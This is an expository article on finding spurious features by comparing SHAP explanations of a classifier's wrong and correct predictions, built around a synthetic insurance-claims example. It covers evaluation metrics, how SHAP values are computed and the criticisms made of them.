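# Using SHAP explanations of misclassified cases to find spurious features and retrain a classifier

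## Wrong predictions and spurious features

A classifier assigns each case to a class, such as spam or not spam for an email. Developers usually build one by machine learning, using cases whose classes, called labels, they already know. They describe each case by features, such as a customer's age, and run an algorithm that searches for a rule connecting features to labels. Sometimes the rule includes a spurious feature, which correlates with the label in the training data but has no stable connection to it. The classifier then makes errors on new cases, and those errors tend to have something in common.

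Developers can compute which features pushed the classifier towards each wrong prediction, look for features that recur, change the training data to weaken the link between those features and the label, and retrain the classifier. Rizzi, Di Francescomarino and Maggi (2020), in *Explainability in Predictive Process Monitoring*, proposed a procedure of this kind for business processes, in which a user had to choose the features. Rizzi, Di Francescomarino and colleagues (2023), in *Explain, Adapt and Retrain*, automated that choice.

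### What a classifier learns

A model that fits its training data may not have learned what the developer intended. Bell and Wang (2024) point out in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and that the developer has little control over which one the algorithm finds. Their example is a classifier for cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a rule about background colour sorts the training pictures almost as well as a rule about the animal, but it fails on a cow standing on sand.

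The usual training objective does nothing to prevent this. The algorithm minimises the average loss over n training cases, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ is a penalty that grows as the prediction f(xᵢ) departs from the label yᵢ. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, note that this average does not distinguish incidental attributes from real ones. If an incidental attribute correlates strongly with the label and is easier to learn than the real one, the trained model will rely on it more. Cows on sand are rare, so a model can get every one of them wrong and still have a low average loss. Ye and colleagues trace most such links to how people assemble data sets, which may over-represent some groups of cases or be so small that chance patterns look real.

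### An insurance example

Rizzi and colleagues work in predictive process monitoring, which uses records of past runs of a business process to predict how a current run will end. One of their test cases is a synthetic log of 4,800 insurance claims. Staff give each claim a basic or complex check depending on its value, decide on it and notify the claimant. A questionnaire goes out in parallel. The classifier receives the first seven events of a claim and data such as the customer's age and type (Regular, Silver, Gold or VIP).

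For one experiment they defined the classes by a simple rule, which has nothing to do with whether the insurer paid:

- True rule: a claim is positive if the customer is under 60 and Gold.
- Rule behind the training labels: a claim is positive if the customer is under 60 and either Gold or Silver.

Under the true rule, 26.2% of the claims are positive. A classifier that fits the training labels well will wrongly predict "positive" for a 45-year-old Silver customer. The learning algorithm is working correctly, since any other answer would have raised its training loss. Because the source of the error is known in advance, one can check whether the procedure finds it. This set-up is easier than most real cases because the false link comes from mislabelling and covers a whole group of customers, whereas the pasture behind a cow is a correct but misleading observation.

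### Counting the errors

Suppose that such a classifier makes predictions for 1,000 new claims with correct labels, 260 of them positive and 740 negative.

| | Predicted positive | Predicted negative |
|---|---|---|
| Positive in fact | 250 true positives (TP) | 10 false negatives (FN) |
| Negative in fact | 90 false positives (FP) | 650 true negatives (TN) |

This is a confusion matrix, and each of its four cells is a confusion-matrix quadrant. A false positive is a negative case that the classifier predicted to be positive; a false negative is the reverse. Suppose further that 80 of the 90 false positives are Silver customers under 60. (Rizzi and colleagues file the Silver errors under false negatives in one table of results, but the rule makes them false positives, and their text treats them so.)

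Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are right, 900 of 1,000, or 90%. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are right, TP/(TP + FP) = 250/340 ≈ 0.74. Recall is the share of positive cases that the classifier labels positive, TP/(TP + FN) = 250/260 ≈ 0.96. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall) ≈ 0.83. A harmonic mean lies closer to the smaller number than an ordinary average does, so excellent recall cannot make up for poor precision.

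The same calculation for the negative class gives a precision of 650/660, a recall of 650/740 and an F1 of 0.93. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two F1 scores, 0.88. Rizzi and colleagues report macro-F1 because in several of their data sets one class far outnumbers the other. A classifier that predicted "negative" for all 1,000 claims would have an accuracy of 74% but a macro-F1 of 0.43, because its F1 for the positive class is zero.

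### What makes a feature spurious

In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, due to chance or to a third variable that affects the other two. Machine-learning researchers usually define the term differently. Bell and Wang examined 287 papers on the subject and found only 12 that relied on causal definitions. The most common criterion, used in 126 papers, was that the correlation fails to generalise to unseen data. Other papers called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, could do harm, or would not be used by a human.

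Here, a feature is spurious if its link to the label has no stable basis. This definition falls under the most common criterion, so Bell and Wang's objection to that criterion also applies to it. Researchers rarely specify which new data they mean, and no correlation holds under every conceivable change. "Spurious" therefore has a clear meaning only relative to some population of cases, which for the insurance classifier is future claims with correct labels.

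*UNMASK* (2026), a work on text classifiers, defines a spurious correlation between a label y and an attribute a by the condition P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y) in the training data, which means that knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. Gold and Silver both meet this condition, so telling them apart requires a comparison with correctly labelled claims. Among customers under 60, the positive share for Gold is 100% under both rules, while for Silver it falls from 100% to zero. Customer type is therefore a good feature overall, and the problem is limited to one feature-value pair, customer type = Silver. A developer who deleted the whole column would also lose the information about Gold.

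*UNMASK* also distinguishes the spurious associations in a data set from the subset that the trained model uses. A table of correlations can reveal an association, but finding out whether the model relies on it requires examining the model.

A weak feature differs from a spurious one, which can be the strongest predictor in the training set. Suppose that customers with no earlier claims turn out positive 28% of the time instead of 26%, this year and every year. That feature helps a classifier very little but does not make its predictions worse.

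A feature that does not cause the outcome is not necessarily spurious in the sense used here. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight. The height of the tide has no effect on how bright the night is, but the phase of the moon affects both, so someone could predict tides fairly well from night-time brightness. Statisticians would call that correlation spurious, even though it is stable and useful.

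In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt tested how much such features matter in practice on 16 prediction tasks with tabular data from areas such as health, employment and education. For each task, they selected the features that almost certainly influence the outcome, trained models on those alone, and compared them with models trained on all the features. The models with all the features were more accurate in every task, both on the kind of data they had trained on and in new domains. In the diabetes task, the causal features include education and past smoking, while high blood pressure is largely a consequence of the disease. Adding such consequences to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains.

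*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. Often an unrecorded variable influences both the features and the outcome, and its distribution differs from place to place. A non-causal feature that carries information about this variable lets the model partly correct for it. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, however, causal features did better once the change between domains was strong enough. Still, a developer who removed every non-causal feature on principle would probably end up with a worse classifier. The decision to remove a feature should depend on whether its link to the outcome holds in the cases where the classifier will be used.

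### Why accuracy is not enough

The insurance classifier is wrong about a particular group of customers for a particular reason, but its accuracy and macro-F1 do not reflect this. If its 90 false positives were scattered at random over all kinds of customers, its accuracy would still be 90%. Macro-F1 would not change either, since it depends only on the four counts in the confusion matrix.

Things get worse if the test labels contain the same mistake as the training labels. The 80 Silver customers then move from the false positives to the true positives, and accuracy rises to 98%. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe this as a common situation: developers often draw validation and test data from the same source as the training data, so the spurious link is in all of them and the scores overstate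 how well the model will do elsewhere. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to other cues.)

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs after placing a faint watermark on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen dog picture as more dog-like than a randomly chosen cat picture. These models scored 0.92 on test pictures with the same watermark pattern. Models trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on test pictures like their own training data, and models trained with watermarks spread evenly over both animals scored 0.89 on theirs. When the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs in the test pictures, the first group's score fell to 0.79. Choosing the model with the highest score on test pictures like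 its training data would therefore have selected one that had learned the watermark.

One remedy is a test set in which the spurious feature is not linked to the label. In *SpurBreast* (Won et al., 2025), a collection of breast MRI scans, a feature such as ethnicity correlates with the tumour label in the training and validation data but not in the test data. However, researchers can only build such a test set for a feature they already suspect.

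Explanations of misclassified cases can help a developer identify features that may be spurious. For a wrongly classified 45-year-old Silver customer, an explainer returns a score for each feature-value pair, and customer type = Silver should rank near the top. If the same pair ranks high in 80 of the 90 false positives but seldom in the true positives, the developer has a candidate that no overall score would have revealed. Bell and Wang recount a real case in which researchers inspected heatmaps of a pneumonia classifier and found that it had learned to detect a metal token that technicians lay on the patient during the X-ray, and whose position varied between hospitals.

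However, an explanation is weaker evidence than this story suggests. In experiments by Clark and colleagues, five explanation methods marked the watermark as important even in models trained without watermarks. Whether the watermark was informative in training accounted for at most 3% of the variation in its importance. The result may not fully apply to tabular data, because those methods scored pixels, and a bright mark on a photograph stands out in a way that a customer type does not. It is still reason enough to treat a high-ranking feature as only possibly spurious and to check it further.

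### Four data sets

Rizzi and colleagues divide each log into four parts. For the insurance claims the percentages give these numbers:

| Data set | Share | Claims | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 48% | 2,304 | Fit the classifier |
| Validation | 16% | 768 | Choose its settings |
| Feedback | 16% | 768 | Collect and explain errors |
| Test | 20% | 960 | Compare the classifier before and after the repair |

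The researchers' classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They ran 50 trials to find the settings, such as the number of trees, that gave the best macro-F1 on the validation set.

The unusual part is the feedback set, which supplies the errors that guide the repair. Errors on the training data would be a poor guide because a flexible model can memorise many of its training cases. In the insurance example they would not help at all, because the training labels wrongly mark under-60 Silver customers as positive, so the classifier's predictions for them count as correct. The error appears only on claims with the right labels. The validation set has a milder version of the memorising problem, since the developer picked the settings that did best on it. If errors in the test set guided the repair, the final score would partly measure how well the repair suited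 those particular claims.

Holding back a feedback set works only if the set contains cases where the spurious link fails and the labels record the failure. If the feedback labels had repeated the Silver mistake, the Silver customers would have been counted as true positives, and the procedure would have treated the pattern as one to preserve. The size of the set also matters. At the error rates in the confusion matrix above, 768 feedback claims would yield about 69 false positives but only 8 false negatives, and 8 cases are very few to find a pattern in.

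### The procedure in five steps

1. Explain. Train the classifier, run it on the feedback set and score the contribution of every feature-value pair to every prediction. Rizzi and colleagues use SHAP, a post-hoc, model-agnostic explainer (it needs only the trained model's inputs and outputs) that divides up a prediction by means of Shapley values from game theory. Keep the pairs with the most impact on each prediction.
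2. Group by quadrant. Compare predictions with labels and sort the explanations into those of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.
3. Extract patterns. Within each quadrant, find the sets of feature-value pairs that often appear together, called frequent explanation itemsets. Rank them by the M-score, which measures how much more common a pattern is in one class of cases than in the opposite class, and select those typical of the errors.
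4. Change the training data. Set aside the training cases that match a pattern typical of correct predictions. Among the rest, find those that match an error pattern and replace the suspect value with a random admissible one, so that Silver becomes Regular, Silver, Gold or VIP while the label stays as it was.
5. Retrain and test. Fit a new classifier to the altered data and compare its macro-F1 on the test set with that of the original, which in the Silver experiment rose from 0.76 to 0.96.

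## How SHAP divides a prediction among the features

The procedure starts from a score for every feature-value pair in every wrong prediction. Such a score is hard to define because features act together. For example, being Silver may raise a prediction a lot for a customer under 60 and very little for anyone else. Game theory has a standard answer to a similar problem, which is how players who win something together should divide it. In the early 1950s the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed that each player receive the average amount by which the winnings grow when that player joins. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses this rule as the basis of a general framework for explaining machine-learning models. The framework treats the features as players and divides the gap between one prediction and the average prediction among them. The resulting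 scores are called SHAP values, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations.

### The formula

For a case x and a feature i, the SHAP value is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

- M is the number of features.
- S is a set of features that leaves out i. The sum runs over every such set, including the empty one.
- v(S) is the average prediction when one knows only the features in S, which have the values they have in x.
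- S ∪ {i} is the same set with i added, so the second bracket is the change in the average prediction on learning feature i.
- |S| is the number of features in S, and the exclamation mark denotes a factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1).

The first bracket is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the features in S come before feature i when the features of a case are revealed in random order. The SHAP value of feature i is therefore the average change in the prediction when i is revealed, taken over all possible orders.

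With no features known, v is the average prediction, which serves as the base value φ₀. With all of them known, v is the prediction f(x) itself. In any order the steps lead from the first number to the second, so their averages do too:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

### A Silver customer under 60

Suppose that the insurance classifier gives a 45-year-old Silver customer a 0.90 probability of being positive, and that only customer type and age matter.

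| What one knows | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| Nothing (base value) | 0.30 |
| Silver | 0.60 |
| Under 60 | 0.40 |
| Silver and under 60 | 0.90 |

There are two orders in which to reveal the features:

| Order | Change due to Silver | Change due to under 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Silver, then under 60 | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 |
| Under 60, then Silver | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
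| Average (SHAP value) | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The two SHAP values sum to 0.60, and adding the base value of 0.30 gives the prediction, 0.90. On its own, Silver adds 0.30, and under 60 adds 0.10. Together they add 0.60, which is 0.20 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the formula splits this surplus equally between the two features.

Averaging over the orders matters because a feature's credit can depend on the order. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) examined an older rule of thumb for decision trees, which follows a case down the tree and credits each change in the average to the feature at that split. The rule therefore uses only one order. A tree that splits on customer type first would credit Silver with 0.30, and a tree that splits on age first would credit it with 0.50, even if the two trees made identical predictions.

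Lundberg and Lee list three properties that a fair division should have. The values must add up to the prediction (local accuracy). A feature that never changes v must get zero (missingness). If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every set of other features, that feature's value must not fall (consistency). For a given v, only the Shapley formula produces a division with all three properties. The proof does not specify how to compute v, and most disputes about SHAP concern that choice.

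### Computing the values

Most classifiers need a value for every feature, so a feature cannot be left out the way a player can stay out of a game. Bifarin (2023) explains in *Interpretable machine learning with tree-based shapley additive explanations* that this leaves two practical problems: defining what it means for a feature to be absent, and handling the number of feature sets. Even twenty features form more than a million sets.

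KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, works for any model. It takes a sample of the sets and creates hybrid cases for each one. Features in the set keep the values of the case under explanation, while the others take values from background cases, usually drawn from the training data. KernelSHAP averages the model's predictions for the hybrids and fits a weighted linear regression to these averages, with one yes-or-no variable per feature for whether it belongs to the set. The weight for a set of s features is

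(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of sets of that size. With four features, sets of one or three get a weight of 1/4 and sets of two get 1/8. Small and large sets count for more because they show most clearly what a feature does alone or as the last addition. With these weights the regression coefficients are the SHAP values.

The method is slow, and its results vary somewhat from run to run because it samples. With 1,000 sets per claim and 100 background claims, explaining the 768 claims in the insurance feedback set would take about 77 million predictions. For a kidney-disease data set with 10,745 patient visits and 333 features, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues estimated that model-agnostic methods would need almost two days of processor time to give precise results, or more than three years to also score every pair of features.

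Their alternative, TreeSHAP, works only for decision trees and models built from them, such as the random forest that Rizzi and colleagues trained. Whenever a tree splits on an absent feature, TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights them by the number of training cases that went each way. It tracks all the sets of features at once rather than one by one. For T trees with at most L leaves and depth D, the time grows with T × L × D², compared with T × L × M × 2ᴹ for the direct calculation. With M = 30 features and D = 10, D² is 100 while M × 2ᴹ is about 32 billion. The results are exact for this definition of v, so they do not vary between runs. A second version of TreeSHAP compares the case with each of R background cases and takes time proportional to T × R × L. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues used 200 background cases.

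LinearSHAP needs hardly any computation. For a linear model f(x) = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ with independent features, the SHAP value is φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), the feature's weight times its distance from its average. The base value is the average prediction. (Lundberg and Lee print it as b, which is correct only if the terms wᵢE[xᵢ] sum to zero, as they do when every feature averages zero.)

### Probability or log-odds

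SHAP software can explain either a classifier's probability p or its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are zero at p = 0.5 and grow without limit as p approaches 1. Gradient-boosted trees such as XGBoost, which build each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones, add up their trees' outputs to get log-odds. A random forest averages its trees' outputs to get a probability. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (Lin and Fukuyama, 2026) gives the example of a person whose predicted log-odds of earning over $50,000 a year are −6.75, a probability of about 0.1%.

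Log-odds stretch differences between probabilities near 0 and 1. Raising a probability from 0.50 to 0.60 adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70. A feature that makes an already confident classifier slightly more confident therefore counts for more in log-odds than in probability. With three or more features, this can change which pair ranks first, and so which pairs the repair procedure keeps. No simple formula converts SHAP values from one scale to the other, so a developer has to recompute them.

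### The positive class or the predicted class

In a two-class problem, the probabilities sum to 1, so whatever raises one lowers the other by the same amount. Switching the class being explained therefore reverses the sign of every SHAP value. Whether to explain the predicted class or the positive class makes no difference for a false positive, where they are the same class, but it reverses the signs for a false negative.

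The signs of SHAP values depend on which class the developer explains. For example, a classifier may give a probability of only 0.20 to the positive class for a Gold customer under 60 whose claim is actually positive. If the developer explains the positive class, the base value is 0.30, Gold contributes +0.15 and a complex check contributes −0.25. If the developer explains the predicted class, negative, the base value is 0.70, Gold contributes −0.15 and the check contributes +0.25, which gives 0.80. A developer who keeps only features with positive SHAP values would select Gold in the first case, though it supported the right answer, and the check in the second, which caused the error. Ranking by absolute value gives the same order in both cases, but it discards the direction and so mixes evidence for the right answer with evidence for the wrong one.

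### The background data

SHAP values explain why a prediction differs from the average over the background cases, so a different background gives a different explanation. In the Silver example, the background is a cross-section of customers. Suppose the developer instead compares the claim only with customers under 60, and age and customer type are independent. The base value is then 0.40, age gets nothing because everyone in the comparison is under 60, and Silver gets 0.50. If the background contained only Silver customers, Silver would get nothing.

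None of these answers is wrong. The negative claims that the classifier got right might be a useful background for finding the cause of false positives, since the explanation would then show how the errors differ from them. This background would also change what counts as a large contribution, so a developer who wants to compare the quadrants has to use the same background for all of them. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, add that the usual comparison may be artificial, because there may be no real case with the average prediction.

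### Explaining the loss

A developer who has the correct labels can also divide the loss among the features. A common loss is −ln of the probability the model gives the correct class. Suppose the background is a single claim, so the four numbers in the Silver example are single predictions. The correct class is negative, and the loss rises from −ln 0.70 = 0.36 to −ln 0.10 = 2.30. Silver accounts for 1.18 of the increase and under 60 for 0.77.

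If a Gold customer under 60 had the same four predictions as the Silver customer, the SHAP values of the output would also be the same, 0.40 and 0.20. But this customer's claim is positive, so Gold changes the loss by −0.75. A positive SHAP value for the loss always means that the feature made the prediction worse, whichever class is correct, so the sign has the same meaning for false negatives as for false positives.

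Lundberg, Erion and colleagues tested the idea on a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take. They trained it on one year of records and followed its errors for the next three. They deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 partway through. The overall loss did not visibly change, but the loss attributed to the room 6 feature changed clearly when the swap began.

The method also uncovered two problems that nobody had known about. One was a temporary configuration fault in the electronic records. The other was a feature for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, which improved predictions at first but later made them worse because new technology and staffing had changed how long treating the condition took. This second problem is close to the kind the repair procedure is meant to find. Still, these are three examples from one hospital data set, and one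 of them was planted.

### When features are correlated

The most consequential choice is how to average over the absent features. Here, x_S denotes the known values and X_R the remaining features.

- Marginal (or interventional): v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]. The remaining features take values from the background, whatever the known ones are.
- Conditional (or observational): v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The remaining features take only values that occur together with the known ones.

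The two definitions agree if all features are independent. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a minimal case to show how they differ otherwise. In insurance terms, let one column record whether a customer is Silver (1) or not (0), and let a second column, the card code, be an exact copy. Half of the customers are Silver. The model returns the first column and ignores the second. For a Silver customer:

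| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| v(nothing) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v(type) | 1 | 1 |
| v(card code) | 0.5 | 1 |
| v(both) | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP value of type | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| SHAP value of card code | 0 | 0.25 |

Marginal averaging gives no credit to the card code, a copy of the customer type that the model doesn't use. Conditional averaging gives it half the credit, because the customer type, and therefore the prediction, can be inferred from the card code.

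The drawback of marginal averaging is that it runs the model on impossible customers, such as one with type Silver and a card code for another type. This does no harm here. But suppose the model may use both columns, and let p be its prediction for an impossible customer with only the type set to Silver, and q its prediction for one with only the card code set to Silver. The marginal SHAP values for a real Silver customer are then (1 + p − q)/4 for type and (1 − p + q)/4 for card code. If p and q lie between 0 and 1, the value for type can be anything from 0 to 0.5, depending entirely on these two predictions, which no training case constrains. The conditional values stay at 0.25 each whatever p and q are, so they cannot show which column the model uses.

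### The dispute over the two averages

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average, and used the marginal average as an approximation that assumes independent features. Janzing and colleagues argued that the marginal average should be the definition. They distinguished a customer's real attributes from the numbers entered into the model. Customer type and card code may be correlated in the real world, but someone can enter any combination of them, and only the entered numbers cause the output. An explanation of the model should therefore describe what happens when one input is set without changing the others.

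They also tested linear models, taking a feature's true contribution to be its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Marginal SHAP values came closer to this than conditional ones, both on simulated data and on smartphone recordings of human activity. But this is weak evidence, because for a linear model the marginal definition gives exactly that product. Someone who prefers the conditional definition would not accept it as the true contribution.

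Kumar and colleagues found serious faults on both sides. Conditional averaging requires a model of how all the features depend on one another, and its results change when someone adds a redundant column. Applying their formulas to the Silver example makes the problem concrete. Add an exact copy of customer type, and the values become:

| | Without the copy | With the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Silver | 0.40 | 0.18 |
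| Copy of Silver | – | 0.18 |
| Under 60 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

The predictions have not changed, but Silver now ranks below age. A procedure that keeps only the top pair of each false positive would attribute the error to the customer's age.

Marginal averaging can instead make the explanation depend on how the model extrapolates. For example, if one feature is the product of two others, nearly every hybrid case breaks that relation. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and others, who exploited this weakness by building models that made discriminatory predictions for real people but not for the unrealistic cases that KernelSHAP generates, so the explanations looked fair.

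Another of their objections applies even to independent features. If a model multiplies features that each average zero, SHAP gives every feature an equal share of the prediction. With inputs of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each input gets 0.5, although one is a hundred times the other.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) holds that neither marginal nor conditional values are right in general. It recommends marginal values for questions about the model and conditional values for questions about the data. According to *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023), conditional values are preferable for studying gene expression in patients with a blood cancer, where they identified more of the truly relevant variables. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third definition, which counts a feature's effect on the prediction through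 other features it influences, but it requires knowing the causal relations among the features.

The marginal average suits a developer who is about to alter a training column, because the developer needs to know which columns the classifier uses. However, it can still spread a spurious feature's credit over several columns if the classifier uses copies of that feature. This can happen in a random forest, where each split usually considers only some of the features, so different trees may use different copies.

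*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports that the most common software also takes the marginal view, and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP use it by default. The original default, which follows both branches of a split, lies between the two definitions. It uses information about which training cases reach each leaf, but as Kumar and colleagues note, it gives a value of zero to a feature that appears in no tree. Someone who repeats an older analysis with current software may therefore get different values for correlated features.

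*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) also warns that unrealistic inputs can make attributions misleading when features are highly correlated. Yet the analysts in its study gave the highest clarity ratings to a variant that draws each absent feature separately, which creates even more impossible cases.

### Can SHAP show whether a model uses a feature?

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on using SHAP scores to tell whether small changes in a feature would change the prediction. If the model may be moderately complex, as neural networks are, no rule for reading the scores can guarantee better results than guessing. The theorem covers SHAP and every other method whose scores sum to the gap between the prediction and the average prediction, and which treats each feature separately when the model simply adds up their effects.

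The proof works by holding a model fixed near the case being explained and changing it far away, where some background cases lie, until the feature's score takes any desired value. Kumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with the one-feature function f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of f is zero. At x = 1 the SHAP value is 2, although the function is flat there and any move in either direction lowers the output. The SHAP value is zero at x ≈ −0.41, where the output is rising steeply.

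To test whether the worst-case theorem matters in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard tabular and image data sets, and examined 20 test cases per data set. SHAP was about as accurate as guessing at identifying the features to which a prediction was sensitive. Methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, including plain gradients, could do better on simple tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

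These results do not transfer directly to the insurance classifier. The experiments used neural networks and left out categorical features, and the theorem requires a feature with more than a few possible values, while customer type has four. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested local sensitivity, whereas a developer looking for spurious features may care more about the contrast with typical cases, which SHAP does measure. Their remedy, changing the feature and running the model again, still takes little compute and suits categorical features well. For the 45-year-old Silver customer, the developer would try Regular, Gold and VIP. If the classifier has learned the training rule, the prediction falls sharply for Regular and VIP and stays near 0.90 for Gold. The SHAP value of 0.40 is an average, so it does not show this difference.

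Two other papers use a logical definition of relevance, in which a feature is relevant if its value belongs to some minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) presents functions for which exact Shapley values give credit to an irrelevant feature and none to a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that arbitrarily many yes-or-no functions can mislead in this way. Neither paper establishes how often this happens in trained classifiers.

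*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the problem arises with much simpler functions than those of Bilodeau and colleagues, since a single group of correlated features is enough to cause it. It proposes scoring groups of features. This would fix the example with the redundant column, because customer type and its copy would count as one player and together get 0.40 again. The developer or an algorithm must then decide which features belong together.

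Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. An analysis of errors would need to report at least the output and class being explained, the background data, and how the method averages over absent features.

### Different models, different explanations

Even with all these choices fixed, SHAP values depend on the type of model. Lin and Fukuyama trained a decision tree, an XGBoost model and a neural network on each of three data sets and compared their SHAP values.

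| Data | Accuracy (tree, XGBoost, network) | Features with the largest SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 10 features | 0.89, 0.94, 0.96 | The same two in all three models |
| Handwritten digits, 784 pixels | 0.80, 0.96, 0.98 | No agreement |
| Alzheimer's patients, 39 features | 0.92, 0.93, 0.91 | The same first feature, then different ones |

In the simulated data, two features and some noise determined the class, and all three models relied on those features. Among the Alzheimer's patients, a dementia rating ranked first for every model, but the models differed on which features ranked next, even though their accuracy was nearly equal. The comparison is slightly uneven because Lin and Fukuyama used only the 737 patients with complete records, out of 2,422, for the network, which could not handle missing values. The SHAP algorithms may also have contributed to the differences, since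 tree models can use TreeSHAP while neural networks usually require an approximation.

The models' SHAP values also clustered differently. A decision tree sends each case to one of a limited number of leaves, and its SHAP values formed many small, separate clusters that matched the leaves. XGBoost produced larger and more cohesive clusters. The network that classified the digits was the most accurate model, but its SHAP values were the least orderly, because the same pen stroke falls on different pixels in different images.

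A strong spurious feature like Silver would probably show up in any model that fits the training labels well, but weaker patterns may appear in only one model. A developer who finds a weaker pattern in a random forest's errors should not assume that a neural network trained on the same claims makes the same mistake, and should compute new SHAP explanations after retraining the classifier.

### From the model to the world

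A SHAP value of 0.40 for Silver means that the customer's type raises this classifier's prediction for this claim by 0.40 relative to the chosen background, averaged over the orders in which features can be added. It does not mean that Silver customers are more likely to have positive claims, or that changing a customer's type would change the outcome of the claim. Sarpong and Commey stress that attributions support causal conclusions only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state and which are true even less often.

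A feature's SHAP value also doesn't show that the feature is spurious. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values may help investigate whether a model relies on spurious correlations, but do not answer that question directly. In the insurance example, the classifier learned to treat Gold and Silver alike, so a 45-year-old Gold customer and a 45-year-old Silver customer get the same prediction and, if the claims are otherwise identical, the same explanation. Their correct labels differ, so the first is a true positive and the second is a false positive.

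## Comparing explanations of correct and wrong predictions

A SHAP explanation lists the features that pushed a prediction up or down, whether the prediction was right or wrong. To find what is peculiar to the errors, a developer has to compare the explanations of wrong predictions with those of correct ones. The result depends heavily on which correct predictions the developer chooses.

### Cases with the same prediction

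The useful comparisons are false positives with true positives, and false negatives with true negatives. In each comparison the classifier gave both groups the same prediction, so whatever usually leads to that prediction is common in both. The differences that remain are more likely to concern the error. Suppose that the 1,000 insurance claims in the confusion matrix break down as follows:

| Customer | False positives (90) | True positives (250) | True negatives (650) |
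|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 86 (96%) | 250 (100%) | 260 (40%) |
| Silver | 80 (89%) | 0 (0%) | 98 (15%) |

In a list based on the false positives alone, "under 60" ranks first, ahead of Silver, even though the classifier is right to use age. Comparing the false positives with the true positives removes "under 60" from the list, because it is slightly less common among the false positives, but keeps Silver, which is 89 percentage points more common. Comparing the false positives with the true negatives keeps both features on the list, because "under 60" is 56 points more common among the false positives and Silver is 74 points more common.

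*Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a study of phishing detection, suggests adding up SHAP values over thousands of failures to rank the features that contribute most consistently to errors. Without correct predictions to compare against, this ranking would have the same fault as the list with "under 60" at the top.

Comparing the SHAP values of positive and negative predictions is a problem because each prediction's values sum to its difference from the average prediction. If the average is 0.30 and the cut-off is 0.50, the values sum to at least 0.20 for every positive prediction and to less than 0.20 for every negative one. The SHAP values of false positives and true negatives must therefore differ, even if the classifier uses no spurious feature.

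Comparing cases with the same prediction still leaves irrelevant differences, such as confidence, which is often lower when the classifier is wrong. For example, if the average predicted probability is 0.90 for true positives and 0.65 for false positives, and the base value is 0.30, their SHAP values sum to 0.60 and 0.35 on average, so many features will seem to matter less in the false positives. Dividing each SHAP value by the sum of the absolute values for that case puts all the cases on the same scale.

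Matching the prediction also makes sense in practice, because nobody knows the correct label yet when a classifier is in use. A bank employee who checks a fraud alarm knows that the prediction is positive and wants to know whether it is a true or false positive.

### Averages for each quadrant

The simplest comparison averages each feature's absolute SHAP values separately for true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. *Data-driven prediction of continuous renal replacement therapy survival* (Zamanzadeh, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses this method on a model trained on records from two hospital systems. The therapy is a slow form of dialysis for patients too ill for the ordinary kind. About half of the adults who receive it die, so the model was built to predict who would benefit. When the features were ranked by average absolute SHAP value, the top ten largely overlapped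 across all four groups.

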